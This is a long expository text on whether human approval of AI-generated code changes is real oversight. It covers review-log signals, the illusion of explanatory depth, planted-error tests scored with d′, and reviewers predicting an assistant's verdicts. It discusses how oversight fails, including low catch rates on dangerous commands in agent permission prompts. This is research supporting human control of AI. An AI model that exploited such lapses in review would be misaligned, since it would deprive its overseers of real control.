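### Time, comments, overrides and edits

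*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends using approval delays, edit rates, rejection rates and the quality of a sample of reviews to judge whether human approval is a real control. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. The other measures can't establish much without the sample.

**Time.** A very short review is more informative than a long one. If the developer approves forty changes in ten minutes, she has spent an average of 15 seconds on each, too little to work through a retry loop. She may have read them earlier, so it is worth asking her before drawing a conclusion. A long delay shows almost nothing, since she could have been reading, waiting for a test to finish or having lunch. A record of how long the page was open would only put an upper limit on how long she looked at it there.

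**Comments.** A specific comment can be good evidence of understanding if the reviewer wrote it. For example, "What happens if the provider deletes the reference number before the last retry?" is hard to write without some grasp of the change. But AI may have written the comment. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 23% of those asked how they use AI for review had it generate comments and post them automatically, unchanged. Counting such comments as human work makes the review look more thorough than it was. A lack of comments is also ambiguous, because 38% of respondents to another question said they had become more selective about which comments they leave.

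Analysing the wording of comments doesn't solve the problem. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues tested whether comments became less varied, less technical or less constructive as reviewers gained experience, and found no steady decline. They then trained a model to predict whether a group of five comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's history. It scored 0.74 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, but always answering "later" would have scored 0.71. Even a much higher score would show only that a reviewer's comments had changed, perhaps because she had moved to a different part of the code.

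An **override** is a decision against the AI's recommendation. It shows that the reviewer didn't simply accept the AI's verdict, but she may still have been wrong. In the earlier example of an assistant that recommends approving 100 changes, ten of them flawed, the careful reviewer overrides it 15 times and is right six times. Someone who overrides it 15 times at random is right once or twice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. The reasons reviewers give are especially useful, because a specific reason can be checked against the code. A reviewer who never overrides an assistant may be deferring to it, or the assistant may not have made a mistake yet.

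**Edits.** What a reviewer changes in the AI's work before accepting it is better evidence of her understanding than how often she makes changes. Renaming a variable requires very little understanding. If she makes the program save the reference number before the first request, she has probably thought about how a double charge could happen. But she may have accepted another AI's suggestion after asking it to improve the code, and the platform would still record the edit under her account. If she leaves the work unedited, that may mean only that it was good. The way people accept an AI's edits can also affect how well they understand them, but measuring that effect requires a comprehension test.

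## Why reviewers misjudge their own understanding

Since the log can't show what the developer understood about the payment change, the easiest option is to ask her. She could tick a box labelled "I understand this change" next to the approve button, or rate her understanding from 1 to 7. But she may answer honestly and still be wrong. She usually hasn't had to explain the change or predict what it will do before answering, so she can only report how well she feels she understands it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people feel they understand more than they can explain.

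### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth: people think they understand how something works better than their own explanation of it shows. Their experiments followed a procedure that Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
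2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, showing how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question about the items that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated the four items again after these stages and gave lower ratings than at the start. Across two of the original studies, the drop was 0.49 standard deviations, according to a later calculation that Gaviria and Corredor cite. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the new average would be higher than only about 31% of the original ratings.

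That is a moderate change in how people rate their own understanding. It doesn't measure how much they knew, because someone who writes a wrong explanation and is pleased with it has no reason to lower her rating.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta). People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but an explanation has no such obvious test because it can always go one level deeper. However, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a later thesis from the University of Waterloo, found that people also overestimated their understanding of familiar film plots, though not of common procedures.

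A developer reviewing an agent's change needs to know facts, such as which files changed, and procedures, such as how to undo the change after it goes live. She also needs to understand the mechanism that prevents a customer from being charged twice. Her rating of her own understanding is probably least reliable for the mechanism, which matters most.

Experts can also overestimate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. The graduates presumably knew more about their field than other people did, but not as much as they claimed. A senior developer who has worked on payments for years may therefore review the payment change better than a newcomer would, yet overestimate her understanding of it by more than the newcomer does.

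### Where the false confidence comes from

One cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) tested this idea by asking 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler and a desk fan. About half the students saw a picture of each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones. Only the spray bottle got almost the same rating from both groups.

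In a second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions. Students who answered questions about mechanisms then rated their understanding of devices lower than did students who answered questions about use, although nobody had told them how well they had done.

So reminding people that a device has a mechanism is enough to lower their ratings. It is less clear whether the lower ratings are more accurate, because the students who saw the pictures never had to explain the devices. Confusing knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works can't be the only cause of the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates, although it may have been slightly smaller for these.

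The developer knows that the purpose of the payment change is to rescue orders when the provider is slow. If someone asks whether she understands the change, she may base her answer on that alone. It would be better to name the change's parts in the question. In research that Zemla and Corral cite, people gave lower and more stable ratings when asked how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works. A review form could likewise include the question "How well do you understand how the retry loop and the reference number together prevent a second charge?"

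*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises several other causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. People who can name the main parts of a system often assume they know how those parts work. People also overestimate how much they will remember of something they have just looked at. Most people get little practice at explaining complicated things, so they rarely find out how badly they do it. A developer with the code open can see and name the loop and the line that creates the reference number. She may not discover until she closes the file that she can't say why their order matters.

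Another cause is that people mistake information they can easily access for their own knowledge. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on internet search. People who had just searched online for explanations rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects than people who hadn't searched. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content read, and it appeared even when the search turned up no answer. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the basic result. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching.

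For many purposes this is hardly a mistake, since people nearly always have the internet with them. If the developer can ask an AI assistant about reference numbers whenever she likes, it may not matter whether she remembers the answer. But in assisted review, she is supposed to check the AI. If her sense of understanding rests on being able to ask the assistant, she has no way to notice when it is wrong. She also has to know that there is something to ask, and a person who already feels she understands has little reason to look.

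Good results can create the same feeling. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists often believe they understand a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it well. Their oldest example is from the 1690s, when someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most likely. Newton calculated the right answer, but his explanation missed the real reason and would have given wrong answers to slightly different problems. The essay relies on examples like this one rather than on an experiment. Still, a reviewer who has watched all the automated tests pass is in a similar position, with a correct result and perhaps a wrong idea of why it is correct.

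Reviewers probably also overrate their understanding because they are supposed to understand the work. Gaviria and Corredor found in earlier studies that the illusion was larger for topics people thought they ought to know about, but their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated and explained events from their country's history, did not reproduce this effect. Nor did the illusion grow when students had to rate themselves quickly while remembering dot patterns and syllables, though one might expect busy people to overrate themselves more. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but this came from an exploratory analysis and is at best a hint that developers overrate themselves more when they review many changes while distracted.

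### What a fall in the rating means

In the six preregistered experiments of the Waterloo thesis, participants who explained how a helicopter or a zipper works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood speedometers, even though they hadn't tried to explain speedometers or learned anything new about them. This is the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation of experiments like these, which is that people lower their rating of an item because trying to explain it reveals a gap in their knowledge.

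When people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, they may feel less knowledgeable in general. Suppose a developer rates her understanding of a payment change and a search page change at 6 each. After trying to explain the payment change, she rates them at 4 and 5. If the attempt shook her confidence in both equally, only one of the two points lost on the payment change reflects a gap she found there. Without the search page ratings, both points would seem to reflect that gap.

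The thesis proposes two reasons for the fall. After a failed explanation, people recognise gaps in their knowledge of that item, and they also temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things. When ChatGPT graded the explanations, the results showed that people lowered their ratings more when there was a larger difference between how well they thought they understood an item and how well they explained it. This held only for the items they had explained. The two effects together fit the evidence better than either alone, although the grades came from a language model and the relationship is only a correlation.

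The size of the fall also depends on details of the questionnaire. In the thesis, participants showed no illusion when common procedures were added to the items in an otherwise similar design. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) raises another possibility, that people misread what the first rating asks for, in which case some of the fall would come from learning what the scale means.

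Someone running a review process can correct for this by scoring the explanations themselves. Suppose two developers review a change to how a program retries payments, and both rate their understanding at 6. One writes that every retry carries the reference number created before the loop, so the provider ignores the repeats. Writing this makes her wonder how long the provider keeps the numbers, and she lowers her rating to 4. The other writes that the program checks whether the first payment went through before it tries again. This is wrong but sounds reasonable, and he leaves his rating at 6. Anyone looking only at the change in ratings would conclude that he had judged himself correctly and she had been overconfident. A colleague who read both explanations would see that she understands the change better and is the one who should approve payment code.

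In nine studies by psychologists at Washington and Lee University, reported by the British Psychological Society, people became less overconfident after briefly reflecting on their knowledge in a specific way, without writing an explanation. A prompt like this takes almost no time and might persuade a reviewer to look again before she approves, but it produces no explanation to score. Lower ratings also aren't necessarily more informative. If every reviewer took one point off, the group would be less overconfident on average, but the ratings would be no better at showing which reviewers understood the change.

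### Ratings after an AI's explanation

Most of this research concerns everyday objects such as zippers and bicycles. Chromik and colleagues ran an early test of whether the illusion also affects people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants played private lenders on a website where people ask for loans. An AI model used seven facts about the borrower and the loan to estimate the risk that each borrower would miss a payment.

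The explanations started from 32%, the share of borrowers in the data who had defaulted, and showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimate. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered it by seven percentage points. Such an explanation is accurate about a single applicant but can mislead people about the model as a whole, because the same fact may matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another, depending on everything else about them.

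The researchers studied 40 people in moderated video sessions and 107 who worked alone online. The online group first spent up to five minutes with only the model's predictions. All participants then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

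| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant that the person thought they understood how important the facts were relative to each other. The online participants rated themselves slightly above 4 before they had seen any explanations. Exploring the explanations raised their ratings further, but by the end 72% of them rated themselves lower than they had just after exploring.

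Writing an explanation clearly lowered ratings only in the moderated group. Those participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes online, so perhaps people have to work at an explanation before they notice what is missing. The groups also differed in other ways, since the moderated participants came from a university mailing list and had someone watching them. Still, the online result suggests that if a team adds a compulsory "explain this change" box, reviewers could fill it in quickly and remain as confident as before.

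People also didn't notice that they were doing badly on the prediction questions. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight right and the online group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants' ratings stayed about the same until they saw these results.

The low scores make the ratings look worse than they were. In six of the questions, participants had to choose the 20-percentage-point range that contained the model's estimate, and someone could know which facts matter most and still choose the neighbouring range. On average, their answers were between 1.0 and 1.3 ranges away from the correct one, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something. The final fall in ratings may also be partly due to the general discouragement that the Waterloo thesis describes. Chromik and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't ask for ratings of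 anything unrelated. The study does provide good evidence that people's ratings could stay high through an entire test on which they scored not far above chance.

The recent preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* examines whether chatbots make the illusion worse. In the study, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group received the same answers directly, and a control group received nothing. Everyone then wrote explanations and rated them.

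Students in the chatbot group overestimated their later self-ratings by more than students in the other groups did. A general loss of confidence probably doesn't explain the difference, because all three groups had to write explanations. Scorers also found the chatbot group's explanations less accurate than those of students who had received the same texts directly. This result is more important because it doesn't depend on the students' ratings of themselves.

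The study concerns what happens when people get explanations by asking a chatbot. Because the texts were identical, it provides little evidence about whether AI writes good explanations. The students may have read less carefully because they felt they could always ask again, or using the chatbot may have taken some of their attention. The design can't separate these possibilities. The first would fit the research on internet search and another experiment, described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, in which most participants pasted questions into a chatbot and accepted the answers with little checking.

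The study is small. An even split would put 34 students in each group, while Gaviria and Corredor report that reliably detecting an illusion of the original size takes about 64 people per group. A small study that finds an effect can easily exaggerate it. The students also weren't reviewing anything. A developer who reads an AI's summary also has the code, and can use the summary to find the right line and check it. This experiment doesn't show whether reviewers who do that still overrate their understanding.

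### When a self-rating is still worth collecting

Self-ratings do carry some information. Heck and colleagues (*Swiss Psychology Open*) cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their ability test scores. They also cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses, covering many kinds of ability, that found a small but consistent positive relationship. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 means that when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating scores higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This correlation might be useful for comparing large groups of reviewers, but it is far too weak to show whether one developer understood one change.

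People can rate their own understanding more accurately under good conditions. In the three experiments of *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025), people read either an introduction to natural selection or an unrelated text. Those who read the introduction became more confident that they understood natural selection, and this increase matched their gain in knowledge. Telling people that the topic was complex did not change their confidence. Taking a test before reading, with feedback on what they already knew, helped them judge themselves accurately.

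This need not contradict the chatbot study, because the two measured different things. People can judge correctly that they have learned a lot from a text and still overestimate how much they know in total. In addition, the introduction was written to teach, whereas an AI's summary of a code change mostly describes what the change does and whether it looks safe.

The benefit of feedback is consistent with Chromik and colleagues' finding that ratings in both groups fell after people saw their test results. A team that wants usable self-ratings could regularly ask reviewers a few questions about changes they have approved and show them the correct answers. A general warning that AI-written code can be deceptive would probably help much less.

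When reviewers rate their own understanding, a low rating deserves more attention than a high one. They have little to gain from admitting that they didn't understand something, and the admission may delay the change. A low rating can still be wrong, for instance if a reviewer has just failed to explain something else and feels less sure of everything. But following it up takes little effort, whereas accepting a mistaken high rating could let a double charge through.

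For that reason, asking the reviewer on the form what she is least sure of is more useful than asking whether she understood. If the developer writes that she doesn't know how long the payment provider keeps its reference numbers, somebody can check the provider's documentation before the change goes live. If she writes "nothing", the team has learned very little, and for a payment change someone should ask her to explain why the second request is harmless.

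## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A developer can rate her understanding of a payment change at 6 out of 7 and still approve a version that charges customers twice. A more direct test is to give her a change with a planted error and see whether she approves it. The person who planted the error knows the right verdict, so the team can calculate a catch rate without waiting months for real flaws to surface.

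### How to plant an error

The flaw has to be one that could really occur and that nothing else will catch first. Past incidents and the AI system's earlier mistakes are good sources. In the payment change, for example, a colleague could move the line that creates the reference number into the retry loop, which the existing tests would miss.

A planted error that makes the tests fail would be a poor measure of a reviewer's understanding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

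An expert in the subject should confirm that the planted error is real and that the reviewer has everything she needs to find it. It also helps if the error has one definite location. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed answers to hard questions, for research on how people and weaker AI models can check stronger ones. For one part, they asked experts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. Each of these answers also needed a clear first error, so that other experts would agree on the step where it went wrong.

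The team then decides how often planted errors will appear and keeps that rate for the whole test, because the rate affects how people review. Airports that use this method plant a threat in 1% to 4% of bags.

Reviewers mustn't be able to tell which items are planted. A planted change should come from the same account as the others, at the usual times and with the usual kind of AI summary. If the assistant points out the flaw, the reviewer can catch it just by reading the summary, so the team should record what the assistant wrote about each planted item. Reviewers can know that some items are planted, as airport screeners do, and there are ethical reasons to tell them.

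No planted error may take effect. The shop's platform should refuse to merge the broken payment code even if everyone approves it, but only after the verdict, because an earlier refusal would reveal that the error was planted. The original change still needs a review, just as an airport screener who spots a planted threat has to inspect the same bag again after the system removes the threat.

Finally, the team scores catches and false alarms together. An ordinary change that a reviewer rejects may contain a real flaw nobody knew about, so an expert should check these rejections before the team counts them as false alarms.

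### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic used planted errors in a study of Claude Code's permission prompts, published in August 2026. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

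Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check built into the product blocked 89% of the same commands.

Approval was always the wrong answer in this test, unlike in ordinary use. With so many testers, chance alone would move the overall catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and a bad command could not have damaged anything they cared about, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. People who know they are being watched may also take more care than usual, which would have the opposite effect.

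Each tester met only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the study which individuals were careful. The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the rest in other ways. Habit is still a plausible reason for the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, as it did in the 97% approval rate for ordinary prompts.

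The figures don't include how often the testers blocked harmless commands. Without that rate, a catch rate of 13.6% could mean that they couldn't recognise a dangerous command, or that they had some suspicion but rarely acted on it.

### Twelve experts and an unreliable assistant

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates. The paper's AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities by themselves. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5.

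The researchers changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't say that they had altered any scores. They later excluded eight of the altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video.

An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch. By that standard, the experts caught 44% of the 26 remaining errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A team that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch errors.

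The experts had an advantage over many reviewers because they formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. Teaching quality is also partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other. One researcher, who could see the AI's comments, decided the correct scores. But the main result hardly changed when Dong and colleagues calculated the correct scores from the experts' first ratings instead.

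Dong and colleagues also report that experts often recognised a bad score without revising their own. They changed their scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change her own score. In code review, the verdict to count is the one that decides whether a change goes live, so a developer who privately disagrees with the summary but approves the change has not caught the error.

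### Separating ability from caution

The sensitivity index, d′ ("d prime"), corrects for the way a reviewer can raise her catch rate just by rejecting more items. It comes from signal detection theory, in which each verdict depends on how suspicious an item looks to the reviewer and how suspicious it has to look before she rejects it.

Suppose her suspicion of sound items follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of flawed items follows another bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′, which measures how well she tells flawed items from sound ones. She can move her threshold without changing d′.

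The formula is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, and lower rates give negative numbers. For the EduPanel experts, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.1. Someone who rejects items at random has the same rate for both kinds, and therefore a d′ of zero.

The same ability can produce very different catch rates:

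| When a reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 rejects | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only when she is nearly certain | 2% | 18% |
| As readily as the EduPanel experts | 10% | 44% |
| On mild suspicion | 30% | 73% |

Plotting every such pair of rates gives a curve, and the area under it is another common measure of ability. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Dong and colleagues calculated an area of 0.77 from the full range of agreement ratings.

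We can check the two measures against each other by calculating the area from d′. If the bell curves have equal width, the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. A d′ of 1.13 gives 0.79, close to the reported 0.77. A small difference is expected because real suspicion doesn't follow perfect bell curves and the experts had only five ratings to choose from.

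The index also helps interpret the figure missing from Anthropic's study, the share of harmless commands that testers blocked. If they had blocked 3% of them, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they had some ability to recognise danger but a very high threshold for acting on it. If they had blocked 13.6%, the same rate as for dangerous commands, they would have had no such ability. Training in what dangerous commands look like might help in the second case, while fewer prompts might help more in the first.

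The formula fails when a reviewer catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to replace 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors is then recorded as catching 95%. With so few items, though, the result depends heavily on the correction.

### How many errors to plant

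The number of planted errors needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The margin of error is widest when the catch rate is 50%. At that rate, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 planted errors. With ten, the margin is 31 points, so a developer who catches five could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

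If the developer reviews forty changes a day and about 3% of them contain planted errors, she needs roughly four months to see ninety-six. Eight developers could reach that total with twelve each, which would give a usable figure for the team but show little about any one member. It would also be better to give each developer different errors. The EduPanel result rests on 312 judgements of only 26 errors, and a different 26 might have been easier or harder.

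Comparing individuals takes a similar amount of data. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The X-ray machines added a picture of a gun, bomb, knife or other banned item to about 2.9% of bags. After each screener had seen about 100 of these pictures, roughly 70% of the variation in scores between screeners reflected differences in skill, and the rest was chance.

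That is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, at least 80% should be real, which took an average of 214 planted threats. Reaching 90% took 481. These numbers rose over the four years because most screeners came to score so well that their results bunched near the top. By the last six months, even reaching 70% took 189.

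### When planted flaws are easier than real ones

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, and a common weakness of the method is that some of these images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, for instance a gun on top of a small purse.

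The screeners found a problem in 65% of images where the system put the threat among loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those where it put the threat in a bag. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch.

The other airport study supports this. Auditors also tried to smuggle real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these covert tests, a lower share than for the planted images. But screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests. An image score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. So planted errors can be useful for ranking reviewers or following a team over time, even when the catch rate overstates how many real errors reviewers find.

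Planted errors in text and code can also be too easy because a fair test uses only flaws that a reviewer could find, which leaves out those that everyone would miss. One of the EduPanel videos contained a real mistake, placing the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The researchers' screening rule would have excluded a planted error of this kind.

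At the online shop, the equivalent would be a flaw that depends on how the payment provider behaves. If it isn't reasonable to expect the developer to know that, the team can't fairly blame her for missing a planted error of this kind. But the team still needs to know that such flaws get past her, and could plant a few and report the results separately.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. The airport's screeners caught more planted threats each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The researchers suggest replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. A software team would have to replace its planted errors much sooner, because developers talk to each other and an error such as a double charge in a payment loop is easy to remember.

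### How planting changes vigilance

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in threshold, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was very consistent.

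More than a quarter of the AI scores in the EduPanel study were altered. If a team plants errors at that rate, reviewers will probably start to expect them and reject more readily than they would in an ordinary queue. As the table of thresholds shows, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 could catch 44% of flaws in the test and only 18% in her normal work, with no change in ability. The team should therefore report d′ alongside the catch rate. If it wants to know the catch rate in ordinary conditions, it should plant errors about as rarely as real ones occur, though it will then take longer to collect enough of them.

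Planted items also affect how people judge the real ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on a platform where people label medical images, using the task of picking out blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. The platform mixes images with known answers into the unlabelled ones and gives people feedback on those with known answers. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. When the researchers raised the share of blasts among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images, and their errors became more evenly split between misses and false alarms.

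Planting errors may make reviewers more alert, but the benefit may be narrow. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among many Ls. A T appeared on 10% of the screens. Adding 50 screens with a T to a block of 250 helped the students find more of the Ts on the ordinary screens.

In a further experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra screens had a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. In a later experiment, 80% of the extra targets were of one kind, and eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that kind. By analogy, if a team's planted errors all concern double charging, its developers may become very good at checking retry loops but no better at noticing a leaked password. Their catch rate would then rise much faster than the quality of their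 reviews. Varying the planted errors reduces this risk.

In the research that Caruso and colleagues combined, people's thresholds also moved further when they learned after every item whether they had been right. If nearly every item is sound, a reviewer who gets this feedback keeps learning that flaws are rare. Giving results in batches may be better, though only one publication tested this, and it found no clear effect. Immediate feedback carries a different risk at airports, where a screener who suspects something in a bag and learns that the system planted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

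All of this research concerns people searching or classifying images, usually for a few seconds at a time. Reading a code change takes longer and depends more on knowledge, so the effects could be smaller or larger in code review. The fall in Anthropic's study is at least consistent with these effects, since testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

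### Asking where the flaw is

Even a high d′ doesn't show that a reviewer understood the flaws she caught. She could reject the broken payment change because the variable names are confusing, and that would still count as a catch. If she rejects 10% of sound changes for reasons like this, she will presumably reject about 10% of flawed ones for similar reasons. With a catch rate of 44%, she would then have found the actual flaw in only about 38% of cases, and the other catches would be accidental.

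The *FindTheFlaws* collection shows that skill at judging whether a solution is correct does not guarantee skill at identifying its error, although its main finding concerns AI models. Recchia and colleagues asked several models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error.

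There is weak evidence of the same gap in people. As a baseline, programmers judged arguments about whether a piece of code worked. They recognised 92% of the flawed arguments as flawed, but their description of the problem matched the reference description in only 60% of cases. When an argument reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason, the match rate fell to 26%. Part of this gap probably arises because experts describe the same problem differently, or because some arguments have several flaws. The researchers also used an AI model to decide what counted as a match.

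A reviewer who rejects a change should say which line is wrong, what will happen because of it and under what conditions. For the broken payment change, a good explanation is that the program creates a new reference number for each attempt, so the provider will treat a retry after a lost response as a new payment. "The retry logic looks risky" is a correct verdict, but it doesn't identify the flaw. GitHub already requires some text with a request for changes, so this adds little work. The team should still accept vague rejections as verdicts. Otherwise reviewers may approve changes they distrust because they can't identify the problem.

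The scorer should not know who wrote each answer and should judge it against a description written before the test. The scorer should also give credit for finding a real flaw that nobody planted.

A miss is harder to interpret than a catch, because the reviewer may not have looked at the line. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some people missed the silent defects after making only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. After the test, the team can show the developer the change she approved and ask her what happens if the provider's first answer gets lost. If she sees the double charge at once, she probably hadn't read the loop carefully. If she still thinks the customer is safe, more time or fewer changes a day won't be enough, because she doesn't understand what the reference number is for.

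## Asking reviewers to predict what the system will do

A reviewer who catches a planted error has shown that she can judge one change. She may still know little about the AI assistant that helps her, including which flaws it tends to miss. The team can test this by asking her to predict the assistant's verdict, then running the assistant and comparing the two.

### Two kinds of prediction

In **forward simulation**, a person predicts what a system will output for a new input. Suppose the developer at the online shop studies 16 past changes and the assistant's verdict on each. She then gets a new change that lets customers enter a discount code at the checkout but doesn't check whether they have used the code before, and she has to predict whether the assistant will recommend approval. If she has noticed that it rarely comments on missing business rules, she will predict that it will.

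In **counterfactual simulation**, the reviewer starts from an input whose output she knows and predicts how the output would change if a known part of the input changed. For example, the assistant recommended approving a payment change and explained that every retry carries the same reference number. A colleague then moves the line that creates the number into the retry loop, and she predicts whether the assistant will still recommend approval. Based on the explanation, she should expect it to object, because each retry would now get a new number. If it doesn't object, her prediction is wrong even though her reasoning was sound, because either the assistant missed the move or its explanation didn't describe what the verdict depended on.

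An AI assistant can give different verdicts on the same input, so the team should run it several times and use the most common verdict. The team also has to ask the reviewer about the assistant, because asking what the altered payment code would do tests her understanding of the code instead.

### Scoring the predictions

Researchers usually measure how much explanations help people predict a system:

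gain = prediction accuracy after seeing explanations − prediction accuracy before

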